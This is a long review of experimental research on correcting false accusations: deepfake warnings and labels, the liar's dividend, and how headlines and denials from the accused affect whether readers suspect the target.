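Reason's *Hit or Myth*, a magazine item, describes experiments by Ruth Mayo, a psychologist at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, in which a substantial share of people forgot the "not" in a denial over time. If a man says he didn't harass a colleague, Mayo explained, listeners "associate the idea of harassment with this person" and may do so again when they next hear his name.

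### Whether a correction spreads the claim to new people

These findings made some psychologists wary of repeating a falsehood at all. In *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2017) warned that articles that set myths beside facts may backfire, because repetition makes the myths familiar and people tend to believe familiar statements.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested whether a correction can spread a claim to people who had not heard it before. They picked a dozen obscure claims, half of them false and half true, such as that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw only fact-checks, which repeated each claim beside the word "TRUE" or "FALSE" and gave no reasons. A control group saw nothing. A week later, both groups rated statements that tested whether they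 reasoned as if the claims were true.

The researchers made backfire more likely by waiting a week, which is long enough for people to forget a bare label while the claim still feels familiar. The table gives the scores for the false claims from 0 to 10, where a higher score means reasoning more in line with the falsehood.

| Experiment | People in the whole experiment | Never saw the claims | Saw only the corrections, a week earlier |
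|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 939 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3, full attention | 408 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, while memorising dot patterns | same 408 | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small backfire effect, but the experiment was somewhat underpowered and the effect did not recur. In the third, participants who could concentrate on the corrections were less misled than people who had never heard the claims. Across all three, the averages were 5.06 without exposure and 5.01 after a correction.

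Other replications have had similar results. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce an earlier report that corrections of vaccine myths backfire. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes three experiments on invented events, which generally found no backfire even after a week. When participants had reason to distrust the correction, however, their written answers showed a backfire, though their ratings did not. The article's example is a city spokesperson whose denial looks self-serving, which is how many people will hear a denial from the accused.

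This is reassuring for most falsehoods, but it is weaker evidence about accusations because people's initial beliefs differ. Participants who had never seen the obscure false claims rated their believability at about 4.4 out of 10, since an odd claim about an unfamiliar subject could be true or false. Few people would think a stranger about as likely as not to have committed a crime. When a correction of an obscure claim fades, readers can return to being unsure without harm, but if a denial of a crime fades and leaves readers unsure, the accused is much worse off than before the accusation.

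The outcome also differs. Ecker and colleagues measured whether people accepted a claim, but an accusation can also lower their opinion of a person even if they don't accept it. Wegner's denial headlines, which did cause damage, are closer to the situation of someone who first hears of a charge from its denial. An editor should therefore assume that a report harms the target a little among new readers, and that h in the break-even calculation is small but above zero.

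### Repeating the claim, and in what order

A reader who has already seen the fake needs to know which claim a correction is about. Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which corrections that repeated the falsehood worked better than corrections that avoided it. They also cite a flu-vaccine study in which a leaflet that paired myths with facts did best and one with facts alone did worst. They propose that people who consider the claim and its correction together notice the conflict and update their view.

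*Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* recounts that researchers once discouraged corrections for fear of making falsehoods more familiar, but changed their advice when later studies showed that corrections usually improve memory and accuracy. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend repeating a falsehood only to correct it, keeping the repetition brief and the correction more prominent.

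Repeating a false claim without a correction, for example in a headline, still does harm. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, people who had seen the false claims alone a week earlier scored 5.51, half a point higher than those who had seen nothing.

The order of fact and falsehood in a correction matters less than the popularity of the "truth sandwich" suggests. Van der Linden and colleagues report that corrections worked equally well whichever came first, but this applies to people who read the whole correction.

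Corrections also wear off. In the second experiment, people who saw only the fact-checks scored 3.65 immediately afterwards, compared with 5.01 for the control group, but 4.99 a week later. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore advise repeating corrections, and cite a study in which some benefit lasted up to two years. A repeated correction of a fabricated accusation is best sent only to people who saw the accusation.

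### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a retired detective in a fake video says he covered up a mayor's corruption. The local police have no record of such an officer. A newspaper drafts the headline "Did the mayor take bribes? City hall denies detective's claim."

The first headline to drop is the one phrased as a question. Wegner's experiments with headlines suggest that asking is enough to do damage, and readers will suppose that the newspaper has some reason to ask. The remaining option is "Mayor denies taking bribes."

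A denial from the accused comes from the person with the most to gain from it, and the experiments on standalone corrections found signs that these corrections backfired when readers distrusted the source. An independent source is better, as in "Police have no evidence that mayor took bribes."

The new version resembles the prosecutors' letter in Nyhan and Reifler's experiment, which left more than two-thirds of the suspicion in place. Readers are still left wondering why a detective would say such a thing. The headline "Detective who accused mayor never existed, police say" would explain the accusation without mentioning the bribes.

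Mayo's work also suggests changing the headline, because readers who forget "never existed" would be left remembering a detective who accused the mayor. With "Forger invented the detective in mayor video, police say", whatever they remember would concern the forgery. That headline would also still be accurate if the man on screen turned out to be an actor, as he probably was in the Walz video.

The first paragraph of the article can then name the charge once, in general terms, next to the evidence that the detective is invented, because readers who have seen the video need both together. Some will still think a little less of the mayor, as Cohen and colleagues' participants did of candidates even after a news organisation had cleared them.

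## Experiments on deepfakes that viewers are told are fake

A news outlet that shows a fake confession normally adds a notice that it is fake. The experiments on written accusations suggest that some suspicion would remain despite the notice, but their participants only read about a senator or a student. Psychologists have now run similar tests with video. They make a deepfake that incriminates a fictional person, warn some viewers about it, and ask everyone whether the person is guilty.

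### A bribe confession with a warning

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Two used a one-minute video, apparently from a hidden camera, in which a fictional local government official sits in a bar and admits taking a bribe.

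The researchers filmed an actor performing the scene, then used face-swapping software to put another actor's face on him. The real video and the deepfake therefore had the same script and setting. They also made a control video by covering the incriminating words in the real footage with slot machine noise, so its viewers saw the same man in the same bar but learned almost nothing about a bribe.

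Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while others read a generic warning to be aware that deepfakes exist. Both groups then read a short definition of "deepfake". After the video, participants rated whether the official was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Zero meant "impossible to say", which is roughly what someone who completely disregarded a fake confession should answer.

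In November 2022, 175 Americans watched either the control video or the deepfake with the specific warning. The average guilt rating was 0.87 among warned viewers and −0.40 among control viewers. Warned viewers also thought the official less suitable for a public post. But nobody watched the deepfake without a warning, so the experiment couldn't show how much the warning had reduced the deepfake's effect.

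Clark and Lewandowsky ran an experiment in April 2023 with 275 Americans in seven groups of 34 to 48 people. Participants used a scale to rate whether the video was a deepfake.

| Video | Warning | Is he guilty? | Is it a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, with the confession covered by noise | None | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
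| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | Generic | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Specific | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, viewers could not tell the deepfake from the real video and thought the official about equally guilty in both. The specific warning cut the guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.62. Even with that warning, the fake confession raised the rating 0.91 points above that for the control video, compared with 2.43 points without a warning, so more than a third of its effect remained. Because the groups were small, the true remaining effect could be anywhere from slight to large.

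The third experiment, in September 2024, was about a much less serious matter. In a two-minute video, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating a meat burger. The researchers made the deepfake with generative AI trained on one three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story. Among 223 people in Britain, the average rating for whether she had eaten the burger was 2.00 after the real video without a warning and 1.04 after the deepfake with a warning.

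This experiment had no control video, so nobody knows how participants would have answered without hearing a confession. Some may have thought it quite likely that a vegan had lapsed, whatever the video showed. The bribery experiments are better evidence that a fake can damage someone despite a warning.

### Viewers who agreed that the video was fake

Some warned viewers didn't believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said the video was a deepfake. Of these, 54% in the 2022 bribery experiment, 45% in the 2023 bribery experiment and 50% in the influencer experiment still judged the person guilty because of what they had seen in the video. In the bribery experiments, 10 to 12% of the control viewers did so.

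These groups contained 52, 47 and 30 people. "Agreed" may also be too strong a word, because the researchers counted "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together. The groups therefore probably include people who thought the video might be fake, and it isn't irrational for them to think the official might be guilty.

Doubt of this kind explains the 2023 and influencer results better than those from 2022. In the 2023 and influencer experiments, warned viewers who accepted that the deepfake was fake gave average guilt ratings of 0.43 and 0.67, which implies averages of about 1.1 and 1.6 for those who didn't. But in 2022, viewers who accepted it averaged 0.87, the same as the whole warned group, so recognising the fake seems to have made no difference to their verdict.

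Participants also relied more on what they noticed in the video than on the warning. Of the viewers who got the specific warning and called the deepfake fake in 2023, 43% cited the warning as a reason, while 71% cited something in the video, such as a visual defect. In the influencer experiment, the figures were 20% and 80%. Deepfakes have improved since then, so viewers will find fewer defects and will have to rely more on a warning that many of them don't seem to trust.

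### A fake witness to a hit-and-run

In the car crash study by Spearing and colleagues, the deepfake shows a podcast guest accusing a politician who never appears. Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on this study, so it isn't a fully independent check, but it is much larger, with two experiments of 1,250 people each.

Participants first read a 399-word briefing that included statements about the crash from another witness and about the victim's injuries. It also quoted the politician complaining about the dangerous road and promising that the culprit would be caught. A control group stopped there, while everyone else watched the podcast. Some viewers first read that it had been flagged as a deepfake and was "likely to be false". In both experiments, the warning lowered suspicion but did not remove it.

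In one of the experiments, the researchers also varied the woman's accent. British participants thought the politician slightly guiltier, and the video less likely to be fake, when she spoke with an Indian accent. The researchers had expected them to discount the accusation in that case, because earlier studies had found that listeners tend to trust foreign accents less. They suggest that people notice the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when it has a familiar accent. The ratings of participants who had no warning give this some support. In that group, suspecting a fake was linked to lower guilt ratings when the accent was British, but not clearly when it was Indian.

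In the other experiment, a voiceover in the style of a news report introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Among viewers who got both the damaging introduction and the deepfake warning, the accusation still had about half the effect it had among viewers who heard her introduced as a doctor and got no warning.

Whether the woman was described as a doctor or a fraudster affected guilt ratings more than the warning did. That is strange, because a deepfake's testimony is worthless either way. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of discrediting a witness, since the doctor's good reputation may have made the accusation more convincing than it would have been with no introduction. The warning also reduced suspicion much less when viewers already thought the woman dishonest, perhaps because there was less suspicion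 left to remove.

Discrediting a fake witness can also harm a real person. The Talarico videos imitated a former pupil who had done nothing wrong, so a newsroom that attacked the speaker's character would have smeared that pupil as well.

### Why the accusation persists

Spearing and colleagues propose that the politician's name fills a gap in the story, since someone must have driven away from the crash. They suggest that accusations had less effect in earlier research because those experiments mostly used several general descriptions of bad behaviour rather than one specific incident.

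The bribe confession fits this explanation less well. The researchers had not told participants that any money was missing, so the official's innocence would have left nothing unexplained, yet suspicion remained. The type of charge doesn't explain the difference either. In an earlier experiment with written stories, a student was falsely accused of one specific act, slapping his girlfriend, and his direct ratings recovered fully.

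Seeing a confession may have its own effect, because viewers remember the official's face as he admits the crime. The briefing about the crash may also have made the politician an easy suspect, since readers expect each character in a short story to be there for a reason and he had no other obvious role. The control group read the same briefing, so the briefing can't explain the whole effect of the video, but it may have made the fake witness easier to believe.

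Nobody has tested whether a warning works better when it includes a reason for the forgery. Spearing and colleagues propose trying warnings that explain the forger's likely motive or how investigators detected the fake.

### Labels and fact-checks that worked better

Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people about fifty short clips of President Biden, each labeled "actual video" or "deepfake". Later in the session, participants saw a list of the statements and tried to recall whether each came from a real or fake video. They correctly identified 93.8% of the fake clips and 84.2% of the real ones, and their opinion of Biden didn't change.

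This shows that people can remember many labels at once, so forgetting probably doesn't explain why warned viewers in the bribery experiments relied on a single video they had just watched. But the experiment tested memory for labels, and someone can remember that a clip was fake and still think worse of the person in it. Every clip was labelled, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the labels helped. Participants were also more than twice as likely to misremember a real clip as fake as to misremember a fake one as real.

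A full fact-check may do more than a one-line label. In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*) found that fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician's reputation. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

Other researchers had less success with fact-checks about well-known politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one made a moderate politician appear to give an extremist speech about immigration. A point-by-point fact-check made people less likely to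 believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

The two findings may differ because the fakes were different. A fact-check that shows a corruption scandal never happened also removes the reason for disliking the politician. Viewers of the Pelosi video mostly doubted it already, so the fact-check gave them little new information. But the researchers used different politicians and different measures, which could also explain the difference.

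*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports that home-made deepfakes gave some people false memories of invented political scandals and, in some cases, cut their stated intention to vote for the target by up to 20%. The researchers then explained the deception to participants. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories, and PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that 86% to 92% could identify the fake story. An explanation from the people who made the fake is about the strongest correction possible, and victims of real smears rarely get one.

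### How far the results apply to real accusations

In the bribery experiments, participants judged a fake video of a fictional official. Film viewers treat a character who confesses as guilty, even though they know an actor is speaking, and some participants may have judged the official in the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in the written explanations but say they can't rule it out.

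Studies of real politicians avoid that problem. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians a post with one of several videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Participants gave the deepfake a low credibility rating, but it still led some to a false belief and harmed their view of her. The participants weren't warned about the deepfake, so the study can't show how well labels work. It does suggest that a video can harm a person viewers know is real, even if they find the video unconvincing.

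Well-known targets have some protection, because viewers can compare a fake with what they already know. Spearing and colleagues think warnings may work better when a deepfake contradicts a famous person's record. But in the Hameleers experiment, the damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, who started with the highest opinion of them. A fictional official is a better model for someone like the Pikesville school principal than for a Senate candidate, because a video may be almost everything viewers know about a stranger.

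Most participants also answered immediately after watching. In the Hameleers experiment, which followed people for a week, the harm had mostly faded by the end, so ratings taken within minutes may overstate the lasting damage. But that recovery does little to help someone accused on the eve of an election, and in everyday life people may see the same accusation again. Seeing the video twice increased the damage among the American participants.

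The experiments also required participants to watch the video. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded anyone who couldn't answer a simple question about it, such as where the official said the money was hidden. On a social network, a warning would lead some people to scroll past the video, which would protect the target, and others to click on it.

### Deepfakes compared with other fakes

Publishing an accusation in writing may be nearly as harmful as showing the video. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this by showing people invented scandals about the US senator Elizabeth Warren in a mock Facebook feed. In a sample of 5,724 people, the scandals deceived 42% of those who saw them as deepfake video, 44% of those who heard them as audio and 42% of those who read them, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake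 news, research finds*, published by Washington University in St. Louis, where Lucas works. The video did no more damage to opinions of Warren than an ordinary attack advertisement.

Dan, by contrast, found that fake videos hurt the politician and text-only fakes did not, although simple edits did as much damage as AI. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* falls between the two, since its deepfakes worked but weren't consistently more effective than text. Video may sometimes be more effective than text, but there is no good reason to think that a written version of an accusation is safe.

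### What warnings do to genuine evidence

Warnings also make people doubt things that are true. In the 2023 bribery experiment, the generic warning did not make viewers more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Yet it lowered the guilt rating for the fake confession almost as much as the specific warning did, and it lowered the rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky think it made people trust video less in general, and they advise against generic warnings. That distrust would help guilty targets as well as innocent ones.

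The researchers also put the specific warning on the real video, telling participants that a genuine confession was fake. The guilt rating fell to 1.29, removing more than a third of the suspicion the confession had caused. This is the liar's dividend, though here the false claim came from an apparently official notice rather than the guilty man. In the influencer experiment, the false warning did not convince people that the real video was fake, and the small drop in the guilt rating could have been due to chance.

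In an experiment by Marquart, people rated an authentic video as less credible after someone accused it of being misinformation or disinformation, and the effect lasted three days. Partisans may need little prompting to doubt a real video. Barari and colleagues showed people a genuine recording of Barack Obama discussing with the Russian president what he could do after an election. Half the Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 20% of the Democrats.

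### Copies without a label

People who get used to seeing labels on fakes may assume that anything unlabelled is genuine. Pennycook and colleagues described this "implied truth effect" in 2020, after finding that putting fact-check labels on some false stories could increase belief in unlabelled false stories.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events shown had really happened. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much.

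If the rise was the same for every unlabelled image, the labels did more good than harm in this feed, because three fakes each lost 0.27 and the other three each gained about 0.05. But if a platform labelled only one copy of a smear and left twenty others unlabelled, the gains would add up to more than the loss, assuming the effect stays the same size when labels are rare. Nobody has tested that assumption, and the effect may well be weaker.

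*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI images made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with those images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. A fake video made with an actor, as the Walz video probably was, might therefore gain credibility on a site that labels AI content reliably.

### Whether to show the clip with a label

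The experiments give most reason to worry about how a clip published by a newsroom affects viewers who don't already know the accusation. In the 2023 bribery experiment, 47% of specifically warned viewers judged the official guilty because of the deepfake, compared with 10% of those who saw the control video. If a labelled clip had that effect on 100,000 new viewers, 37,000 of them would come to suspect the target.

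The real number would probably be much lower, since a news report explains more than a one-line warning and many readers would never play the clip. If the harm were a tenth as large, showing the clip would do more good than harm only if at least 92,500 people were going to see the fake anyway. This uses the earlier break-even assumptions that a response reaches a fifth of those people and changes the minds of a fifth of the people it reaches. Under the same assumptions, a carefully worded report without the clip that made one new reader in 500 suspicious would need only 5,000 such people.

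People who have already seen the fake need to recognise it and learn why it is false, but they don't need to watch it again. A still with a warning across it should be enough for them to recognise it, though none of these experiments tested one. The experiments also don't give a good estimate of how much a later correction would help them, because Clark and Lewandowsky, like Spearing and colleagues, warned viewers before showing them the video.

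The wording of a label also matters. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-made images that had circulated online. Every label modestly reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. "Manipulated" and "false" also made people less likely to say they would share the post, while "AI-generated" made no clear difference.

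*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages persuaded people almost as well with an AI label as without one. That is reasonable for an argument, since its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a confession is worthless if the person never made it. "AI-generated" describes how someone made a file, and people use AI for many honest purposes. A label on a fake confession should therefore make clear that the person never made it, for example "Fake: he never said this". For an impersonated witness, the label could be "Impostor: the real man denies this".

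In the hit-and-run study, people who had read the deepfake warning also trusted the voiceover less, although it was meant to resemble independent reporting. If a newsroom warns viewers about a video and then explains the facts in a narrated introduction, viewers may doubt the introduction too. It may be better to put the evidence, such as the real person's denial, in the article and link to its source so that readers can check it.

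Readers sometimes need to see the footage, for instance to understand how a forger altered a real news broadcast. An editor can then remove the accusation from the soundtrack. Clark and Lewandowsky's control video was similar, and its viewers leaned slightly towards thinking the official innocent. But readers of a news report would know that the missing words were an accusation, so some suspicion would probably remain. The editor should also avoid printing the missing words under the video, since Barari and colleagues found that people believed an invented scandal as readily when they read it as when they watched it.

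## Experiments on what the accused person says

In the deepfake experiments, the warning came from an apparently neutral notice. In real cases, the first person to call the item fake is often the accused, who has an obvious motive to lie. Researchers have tested silence, denial, counterattack and early disclosure as responses, but mostly to written accusations, and often with people who had done what the story claimed.

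### Silence and denial

Nyhan and Reifler's experiment on the fictional state senator also tested the effect of not replying, because one group read the innuendo and no response to it. On a six-point scale, their opinion of him was 0.58 points lower than that of people who read only about his resignation. Among those who also read his denial and the prosecutors' letter, it was 0.39 points lower. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and the experiment did not test the denial without the letter.

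Silence also looks bad for ordinary suspects. In *Anger Damns the Innocent*, Katherine DeCelles, Gabrielle Adams and colleagues report six studies of how people judge someone accused of wrongdoing. Nearly 5,000 online participants, and 136 professionals such as fraud investigators and auditors, took an angry denial as a sign of guilt. They judged people who stayed silent to be at least as guilty as those who denied the charge angrily.

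Observers were wrong to treat anger as a sign of guilt. When the researchers studied 230 students and 401 online participants who had been accused, the falsely accused were angrier than the rightly accused. A summary by SPSP adds that guilty people may sometimes fake anger, though the studies found no sign of it. An innocent person who sounds furious is behaving naturally but will probably be suspected because of it.

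All these participants already knew about the accusation, so the experiments can't measure whether silence keeps other people from hearing of it, as Cara Hunter's party hoped. They do suggest that silence does some harm to the target's standing with people who have seen the fake.

### Politicians who call a true scandal fake

The largest experiments on denials are about false denials. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults in total. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants watched the video, and others read a transcript.

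Some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read an invented statement that falsely called the story misinformation, or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement appealed to general uncertainty, much like Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's remark that "You can forge anything these days." The other counterattacked by blaming the politician's opponents.

After a written scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the counterattack raised it by 0.21, across four of the experiments. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation.

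Video was much harder to deny. Two of the experiments included it, which gave four comparisons with silence, and only one showed a clear gain. In November 2022, the counterattack raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger. The share of people who said they had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen to 8%, from 22% in early 2021.

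Wording may partly explain the difference between text and video. A politician answering the transcript only had to say the story was untrue, while one answering the video had to say somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bigger claim.

The counterattack worked on more people than the researchers expected. It raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party, with no sign of a backlash. The Talarico campaign used this kind of counterattack in its statement about "powerful people" and "foreign bots." The experiments compared the counterattack only with silence, so they don't show whether it works better than a plain denial.

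Another of the experiments, with 2,996 people and written scandals only, compared an appeal to uncertainty, a plain denial and an apology. The appeal to uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also did slightly better than the plain denial, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment did not test what happens when a politician stays silent.

It isn't clear whether people believed the politicians. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44% of those who saw no response thought the politician had really made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a claim that the story was misinformation. Earlier experiments, which asked the question less directly, found no clear change in belief. Some people may have liked a politician more for fighting back, even though they didn't believe what the politician said.

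### Denials of deepfakes

Few experiments test how people respond when an accused person calls a video a deepfake, and Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describe research on the question as very rare. Apart from the video conditions in the work of Schiff and colleagues, the main experiment is the one Grohmann and colleagues report in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two US state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

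On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they blamed a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video, but the researchers attributed only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings to that belief. Most of the gain probably arose because apologising means admitting the offence.

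This conflicts less than it seems to with the weaker video results of Schiff and colleagues, whose video experiments compared false claims with silence. In the study by Grohmann and colleagues, no politician stayed silent. They suggest that familiarity may also explain the difference, because participants in the American experiments had some familiarity with half of the videos, and familiar material is easier to believe. Their own participants were mostly students who had probably never heard of the politicians.

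A politician's bad reputation can also lead people to doubt his denial. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who claimed in a July 2023 post that damaging footage of him was AI-generated. People trusted his post less than one involving an actual deepfake, and some said this was because of his bad reputation. This is a case study of one man's post, so it can't separate the effect of his reputation from that of everything else people knew about him.

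All the experiments on video denials used genuine footage, so the politician who called the video a deepfake was lying. No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when someone truthfully says a video of them is a deepfake.

### Why a true denial gets no extra credit

Participants in these experiments couldn't tell that the denials were false. An innocent person who denies a fake in the same words should therefore gain roughly as much, which is a modest amount if the accusation is written and perhaps nothing if it is on video. Schiff and colleagues remark that public figures rebutting real deepfakes may find there is no "truth-teller's dividend either."

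*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as an inference that can be calculated. A voter sees a damaging recording that a detector has not flagged. Let p be the share of such recordings that are fake, s the share of fakes the detector catches, and f the share of genuine recordings it flags by mistake. Leaving aside digital signatures, the probability that the recording is genuine is:

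(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)]

A guilty politician's dividend is the probability voters should assign to an unflagged recording being fake. Suppose the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If voters think a tenth of damaging recordings are fake, that probability is about 2%. If they think half are fake, it rises to about 18%, even though the recording and what the politician says are the same.

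The same reasoning explains why a bare denial does little to help an innocent person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that viewers think a video has a 50% chance of being genuine. They assume that the target of a fake always denies it and that nine in ten people caught on a genuine video do too. A denial then lowers the chance that the video is genuine only from 50% to 47%.

Suppose the man in the video comes forward and says he never made it. If that happens with half of all fakes but only one in a hundred genuine videos, the chance that the video is genuine falls to about 2%. Evidence helps the accused when guilty people can rarely produce it. A further experiment by the American research team supports this, because a fact-check could eliminate the liar's gain.

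Digital signatures might eventually help both people who release real recordings and people targeted by fake ones. If most cameras signed their recordings, a politician could no longer plausibly disown a signed one, and an innocent target could point out that the fake had no signature.

### Revealing the attack first

Lawyers and public relations advisers use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging news about yourself before someone else can. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research generally found this improved the wrongdoer's reputation. In the paper's main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a fictional politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician, who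 in some versions also explained why he was confessing or how he had found the problem.

The researchers pooled this experiment with five others and found that such explanations made the person seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert. Students also thought the politician had considered the morality of the matter more carefully when he explained why he was confessing (6.3 out of 9) than when he confessed without explaining (4.9).

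Early disclosure doesn't always help. *Softening the blow* (2013) reports that it reduced the harm of bad news for some companies but made no difference for those with a good reputation. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), early disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Voters usually know that a candidate's statement is meant to persuade them.

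More importantly, the news in this research was true. An innocent person has nothing to confess and can reveal only that an attack has begun or is coming. The closest experiment, in Boman's (2021) *Examining characteristics of prebunking strategies to overcome PR disinformation attacks*, is about an organisation. It tested messages that warned 965 people about a fake grassroots campaign on Facebook. Warnings that explained the attack in detail and left readers to judge for themselves helped protect the organisation. Boman also cites an earlier study in which advance messages worked better than strategic silence.

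An organisation loses little by telling its customers to expect false posts, but a person who announces that a video accusing them of a crime may soon appear makes people curious about it, and the forger may never publish it. Early disclosure seems most useful when the target knows that a particular group will see the fake, for example because the forger has threatened to send it to the target's employer.

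### Who is believed

Two survey experiments in 2010 tested who can best rebut a rumour that a new US health care law would require elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with officials. The first had about 1,600 American participants. Some read a news story containing the rumour, and others read the story with a correction that quoted medical and pensioners' organisations. Some versions of the correction also quoted a Democratic or a Republican politician.

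Half of the people who read no story rejected the rumour, compared with about 45% of those who read the rumour alone and 58% of those who read it with the Republican's rebuttal. Readers had less reason to suspect a Republican's motives for defending a Democratic president's law. Among people who passed attention checks, his rebuttal was the most effective correction for both Democrats and Republicans. However, its lead over the other corrections was small enough to be due to chance, and the effects of all the corrections had faded a week later.

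These were written stories about a policy, so they are only suggestive about accusations of personal wrongdoing. Still, a target should look for support from someone nobody would expect to help them, which for a politician might be a member of the rival party. In the Talarico case, it was the man the forger had presented as the victim.

Grady College's *When companies are attacked by misinformation, employees may be their best defense* describes an experiment on a false accusation against a company. Half of the participants saw an employee defend the company on a personal social media account, which made the company's case more credible. The company also did better when it explained why the claim was false than when it only said so. Researchers writing for AMBA & BGA, a network of business schools, similarly found that labelling a story fake did very little for a company's reputation. They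 recommend drawing on other people's opinions.

A story may also be more convincing than a bare rebuttal. *Responding to Online Hoaxes* (Xiao and Cheng, 2025) found in an experiment with 506 people that a company caught up in a geopolitical conflict might do better with a narrative response. The target of a deepfake could describe how they learned of the video and who showed that it was fake.

### Public figures and private people

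Most of this evidence is about politicians and companies, which have press offices and followers. Politicians also have a party. A counterattack on "my opponents" means little from a school principal who had no public opponents. Grohmann and colleagues' participants judged foreign politicians they didn't know, so they resemble strangers who come across a fake about a private person.

Private people also find it harder to get independent confirmation. Lead Stories called Talarico's former pupil the day after the videos appeared, but the Pikesville principal waited about three months for the police. But private people can often choose to reply just to the people who matter most to them, while newspapers print a politician's statement for everyone.

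The experiments have not compared the same denial from a public figure and a private person. The research on angry denials comes closest to a private person's situation. It favors a calm denial, because people who know of the accusation see both silence and anger as signs of guilt.

### What a short denial should contain

| Part of the statement | What experiments tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
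| It says the item is fake | False claims of this kind helped politicians against written scandals, and less reliably against video | True claims work about as well |
| It cites independent confirmation | A denial with a prosecutors' letter removed some suspicion of a fictional senator, and unlikely sources did well against a rumour | A supposed witness or the police could do the same for the target of a deepfake |
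| It gives a reason | Companies gained credibility by explaining why a claim was false | Individuals would gain too |
| It is calm | People took suspects' angry denials as a sign of guilt | The same applies to written statements |
| It doesn't retell the accusation | Rereading an uncorrected rumour seemed to make people slightly less likely to reject it | Leaving out the charge protects the target among people who haven't heard it |

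The case against repeating the accusation is the least settled. In the second health care experiment, with 1,000 people, a correction that repeated the rumour worked at least as well as one that left it out. But that rumour was about a law and already well known, while a statement about a person also reaches people who have never heard the accusation. The accused person can keep the statement general and link to a fact-check for the details.

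A candidate accused in a fake video might therefore write: "The video about me posted on Tuesday is fake, and what it describes never happened. The man it appears to show has told reporters that he did not make it." The first sentence denies the event without naming it, and neither sentence depends on how the forger made the video.

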